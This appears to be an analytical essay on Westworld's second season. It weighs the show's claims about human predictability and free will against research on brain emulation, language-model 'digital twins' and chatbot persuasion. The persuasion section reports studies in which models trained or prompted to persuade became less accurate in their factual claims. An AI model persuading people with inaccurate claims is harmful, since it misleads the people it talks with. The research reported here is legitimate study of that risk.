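High Scalability's *In Defense of Humanity* objects that the park only recorded people playing a game. Games limit what players can do and reward certain actions, so a model built from these records describes "a game character". The essay asks who would want their entry into heaven decided by how they played Grand Theft Auto. This problem would remain even if the guests were representative of the population, since people might shoot a robot bandit on holiday but never consider shooting a neighbour.

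The objection is weaker for James than for the other guests, because his decisive moment took place at home, while Delos knew the others mainly through the park. It is most serious for Dolores, who reads the guests' books to survive on the mainland, where people are not playing a game.

Cinema St. Louis raises a second objection, that nobody has put the hosts through the same test. Dolores and Bernard both change their minds about important things in the finale, but each does so once, in one set of circumstances. James might have looked free too if the system had observed him only once. For a fair comparison, the system would have to run Dolores through the same day millions of times and see whether she ever acted differently.

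Dolores put Bernard through more than 11,000 trials to check whether he matched Arnold. He came very close, and she then decided to make him different because the real Arnold had given in to suicidal despair. Bernard is a copy of a man, and he remains stable in a body because Dolores gave up on making the copy exact.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Delos works out a mind from a person's behaviour, but researchers who want to emulate real brains usually start by mapping the neurons and the connections between them, then simulate the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveyed work on the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly and the mouse. Scientists published a map of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski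 and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

Nobody has yet run the kind of working copy James Delos wanted, even of an animal. Eon Systems came closest in March 2026, when it connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total is high enough. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae but cannot form a memory, because the model's connections don't change with experience.

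The male fly map inspired many online demonstrations, including flies that appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber made little use of what it saw. Its maker had overtrained it on a single track, and it could not play the others.

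## Joy's claim that people are simpler than they think

Joy's claim about people was more modest than the one the Forge's program makes about James Delos. In June 2018 she told Winfield that humans come down to "some rather elementary building blocks", and that, given their drives, "we are maybe simpler than we thought, more manipulable". She was comparing people with their opinion of themselves, and she hedged the comparison with "maybe". She gave no figure for how simple they are, like the program's 10,247 lines.

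Earlier that month, in a talk at the video-game fair E3, she came closer to comparing people with machines. According to The Verge's report, *Westworld creator on the future of AI*, Joy said that real AI was not yet as complex as the darkest fiction had imagined, and that she didn't know whether humans were "as complex as we think we are either". So both may be simpler than people imagine, but she didn't rank humans below machines.

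The claim that humans are simpler than hosts comes from the program in the finale. Nolan repeated a version of it that August, when he told The Hollywood Reporter that humans have the same loops as hosts, "in some ways even smaller". Winter Is Coming's *Westworld showrunners tease a fresh start for season 3* (2018) quotes both creators from that interview, but only Nolan makes the remark. In June, Hooton had told Joy he liked the notion that humans are "too simple", but he immediately changed the subject and never asked what she thought. She did not make the claim to TheWrap or GamesRadar either, though both questioned her at length about the finale. She wrote that episode with Nolan, so she presumably thought the idea worth dramatising, but that does not show that she believes it.

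### Human loops

Joy saw loops in her own life, comparing her commute and shopping to the routine of Dolores, who rides into Sweetwater for supplies each day and then goes home. At a London screening of the finale, Joy explained that season one had explored the hosts' loops and season two turned to the similar loops of humans, according to Screen Mayhem's *‘Westworld’ Season 2 Finale with Lisa Joy and Jonathan Nolan*. She also saw a loop in humanity's recurring violence, and she told The Hollywood Reporter that she had been deeply touched to hear from viewers who had struggled desperately to escape cycles of violence or addiction.

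A commute is weak evidence that people are simple. Someone who takes the same road every morning may have tried the others and found them slower, and will take another if the usual road is closed. Dolores keeps to her route because technicians erase any reason she finds to leave it. Addiction is closer to Dolores's situation, since an addict may badly want to stop and still fail. But the viewers who wrote to Joy knew they were in a loop, which Dolores at first did not.

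William is Joy's fullest human example. In "The Riddle of the Sphinx" he returns to Las Mudas, a village where he once murdered a host's wife to play the villain. This time a bandit named Craddock is terrorising the villagers, and even his dancing recalls William's own behaviour. Joy told GamesRadar that the hosts become almost a mirror to William here and challenge him to change. He plays the hero that day, but later returns to what she called "a standard baseline of behaviour", which is violent and doomed.

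### Predictable, manipulable or unfree

William's relapse does not by itself show that people have no free will, which in the series means the power to override one's own drives. Calling people predictable means only that someone who knows enough about them can forecast what they will do, and calling them manipulable means that someone else can change what they do. Neither claim is about whether people can override their own drives.

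People can have any of these traits without the others. A woman who always keeps her word is easy to predict and hard to bribe. A man who agrees with whoever spoke to him last is easy to manipulate, but nobody can predict his opinions without knowing who that was. A recovered alcoholic who has refused every drink for twenty years is very predictable, even though she overrides a drive each time.

In *Westworld Season Finale, 2.10*, Cranmer (2018) attributes this test of freedom to Ford and reads the series as denying that humans can pass it, because their algorithms always bring them to the same point. By that reasoning, the recovered alcoholic would fail too. The Forge would have to show that people cannot override their drives, and a record of repeated outcomes is not enough to show that.

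Joy treated people as capable of choice even when their behavior is predictable. William shoots Emily in every repetition of his loop, but Joy told GamesRadar of the original killing, "He made a choice, and the choice was wrong." Blaming him for it implies that she thought he had an alternative.

### Nolan's toy steering wheel

Nolan does think free will is an illusion, but for a different reason. Mellor (2018) reported the fullest version of his argument, which Nolan gave at the London screening. He said the finale's proposition that humans lack free will "felt like a bit of a science-fiction conceit" until he read more of the research. An article in *The Atlantic*, probably one by the philosopher Stephen Cave, influenced the episode. Nolan described experiments in which people choose between a left and a right button while researchers image their brains. He said something else in the brain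 makes the choice about a millisecond before the person consciously does.

He compared consciousness to Maggie, the baby in the opening credits of *The Simpsons*, who turns a toy steering wheel while her mother, Marge, drives the car. People look out of the window and imagine they are making the decisions. The finale's title, "The Passenger", refers to the same idea that the subconscious is in control.

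The gap in the real experiments is longer than Nolan remembered. Benjamin Libet, who made this kind of study famous in the 1980s, found brain activity about a third of a second before people reported deciding to move. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues could predict several seconds ahead which button a person would press, but they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The participants also had no reason to prefer left or right, so the experiments reveal little about decisions people think over, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a brother.

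Another difficulty with Nolan's comparison is that Marge and Maggie are different people, whereas a person's subconscious holds that person's own memories, habits and wishes. If the subconscious reaches a decision first, the decision may still be the person's own. The series takes this view of the hosts, since Dolores becomes free when she recognises that the voice directing her is her own. It would be odd to hold humans to a stricter standard and call them unfree merely for having an inner driver.

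After season one, Nolan said in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* that the stories of Dolores and Maeve played with "the difference between having your actions dictated and having them understood". A parent may understand a child well enough to know she will share her sweets without making her do it. Being less predictable wouldn't give people more free will either, because a roulette wheel is unpredictable and has no will.

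Joy offered a human and a host as counterexamples to the idea that nobody changes. The human, Lee Sizemore, spends much of the season trying to save himself, then dies holding off the security team while delivering a grand speech he had written for a host. Nobody would have predicted this from his first weeks with Maeve. He passes Ford's test because he overrides his drive to survive, which is about as basic as any a person has.

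Maeve, the host, could switch off her love for her daughter but chooses to keep it. She is easier to predict than Sizemore, since anyone who had followed her would have expected her to go back for the girl. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person has free will when she has the desires she wants to have, and on that view Maeve is free because she has examined her love and endorsed it. Critics who think she is only following her code can fairly reply that the code might also produce the endorsement, but the same objection would apply equally to a human mother, whose love for her child has biological causes she did not choose.

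### Predicting one person's answers

Researchers have since given language models a harder task than the Forge's, which is to answer questions as a particular person would without seeing that person's answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then took the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. The researchers have since updated the study with the model Claude Opus 5.5.

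The researchers gave the model one person's interview and survey answers, withheld the answer it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person. They also removed survey questions that overlapped closely with the interview or with one another. Two weeks later the participants answered again, so the researchers could measure how consistent people's own answers were.

A second line of work builds "digital twins" from the public dataset Twin-2K-500. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes it as a survey of 2,058 Americans, including 279 questions on personality and 85 on cognitive abilities. In the first tests, the twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% of the participants' consistency with their own answers. However, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) notes that the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

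Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. The researchers scored each twin by how close its answers came to the person's. For example, if a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833.

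| Basis for the prediction | Park and colleagues: exact matches on the survey | Peng and colleagues: closeness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% (the sample's commonest answer) | 0.734 (a generic model) |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Everything available | 72.8% (interview and survey) | 0.748 (over 500 answers) |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

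Detailed knowledge of a person clearly helped the model predict answers on the General Social Survey. The model matched people's answers 92% as often as people repeated their own answers (72.8 ÷ 79.5). That figure slightly overstates the benefit, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. The interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

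In the 19 new studies, the twins were not significantly more accurate with more than 500 answers than with the 14 demographic facts alone. The answers made them somewhat better at telling people apart, raising the average correlation between twin and human from 0.15 to about 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that 0.20 is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

Part of the difference may come from the models, since Park and colleagues used a newer one. The questions probably matter more. People's views on religion or politics are fairly settled and tend to come up in a two-hour conversation, whereas many of the new studies put people in situations they had not discussed. The economic games in the first study support this explanation. The fully informed simulations had an average error of 0.29, no better than the 0.27 for simulations given only demographics,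 while participants repeating the games differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. The simulations also played more rationally than the humans. These results are relevant to Delos's project because the company wanted to know what its guests would do when something was at stake.

People are therefore fairly predictable, but much of that predictability comes from what everyone has in common. In the 19 studies, the generic model, which had no information about the individual, achieved nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random guessing. Some of that comes from the scoring, which rewards safe answers near the middle of a scale. Even so, the result fits Joy's "building blocks" better than the Forge, which has a separate book for every guest. In September 2026, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* took up the still open question of whether the personal part is strong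 and stable enough for twins to stand in for real people in research.

### What a chatbot can talk people into

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also tested how "manipulable", to use Joy's word, people are. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a model that had moved opinion by 10 points would move it by about 15 after a 51% improvement. Tailoring the conversation to the individual and using a larger model both had smaller effects.

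The models persuaded people mainly by finding relevant information quickly and using it strategically. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

People can give an opinion in a survey without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots can change what people do, using real petitions on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. People who discussed the petition with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The versions of the chatbot that most raised support for a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated. A company that could predict everyone's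 opinions would therefore still not know whom it could get to act.

This is a large effect for one conversation, but it is far from control. Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants in a paid survey may give a chatbot more attention than they would at home. Persuasion is also not always manipulation. Someone who signs because she has heard a good argument has questioned her earlier view, which is what a free person must do in the series. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because a person persuaded by a false claim has reasoned from the chatbot's mistake. The experiments support Joy if she meant that a machine can influence many people a little, but they don't show anything like Maeve's power to command other hosts.

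### Trusting a machine with data

Joy worried about this kind of influence before chatbots could hold such conversations. In May 2018, WBUR asked her whether the park's secret data collection related to the news about Facebook and other companies. She answered that the greatest danger from AI was that an intelligence without a body "will fool us into trusting it with data", which people seem to think has no repercussions. She thought such an intelligence could do even more damage than one with a physical form, such as a beguiling robot that looks like a person.

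Joy was right that a body matters little for persuasion. Dolores can charm one guest at a time, while a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once using only text. Joy's emphasis on data fits the evidence less well. Personalisation added less than training and instructions did, so a chatbot can be persuasive without personal data about its user, and people who keep their data private are not as safe as her warning implies.

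Data can still reveal a great deal, as the interviews did in the study by Park and colleagues, but those participants had agreed to answer questions for research. Delos recorded its guests without telling them. The nearest real equivalent is the information companies gather through loyalty schemes and customer records. *Synthetic Personalities* noted in June 2026 that published research still lacked digital twins built from such data, so nobody could say with much confidence how well they would work.

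At E3, Joy described the danger in terms of whole populations. She said people are "susceptible to hacks psychologically", and that it is easy to analyse information "aggregated en masse" in ways that let tribalism defeat nuanced discussion. This version of the danger only requires people in a group to have enough in common, even if nobody knows any of them well. What people have in common is the part of human behaviour that the twins captured best.

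By 2023 Joy was making the point more broadly. She told Pickard that when she was writing the series, she was less concerned with the hacking of machines than with the hacking of humans. She said one only had to understand people's core drives and play to them, as social media and targeted advertising already did, and that AI "doesn't even need to be that powerful" to affect whole nations. The persuasion experiments support her claim about power, since a model's size mattered less than how its makers trained and instructed it. They give less support to her explanation that persuasion works by playing on core drives, because the chatbots succeeded mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it false, faster than anyone in a conversation could check it.
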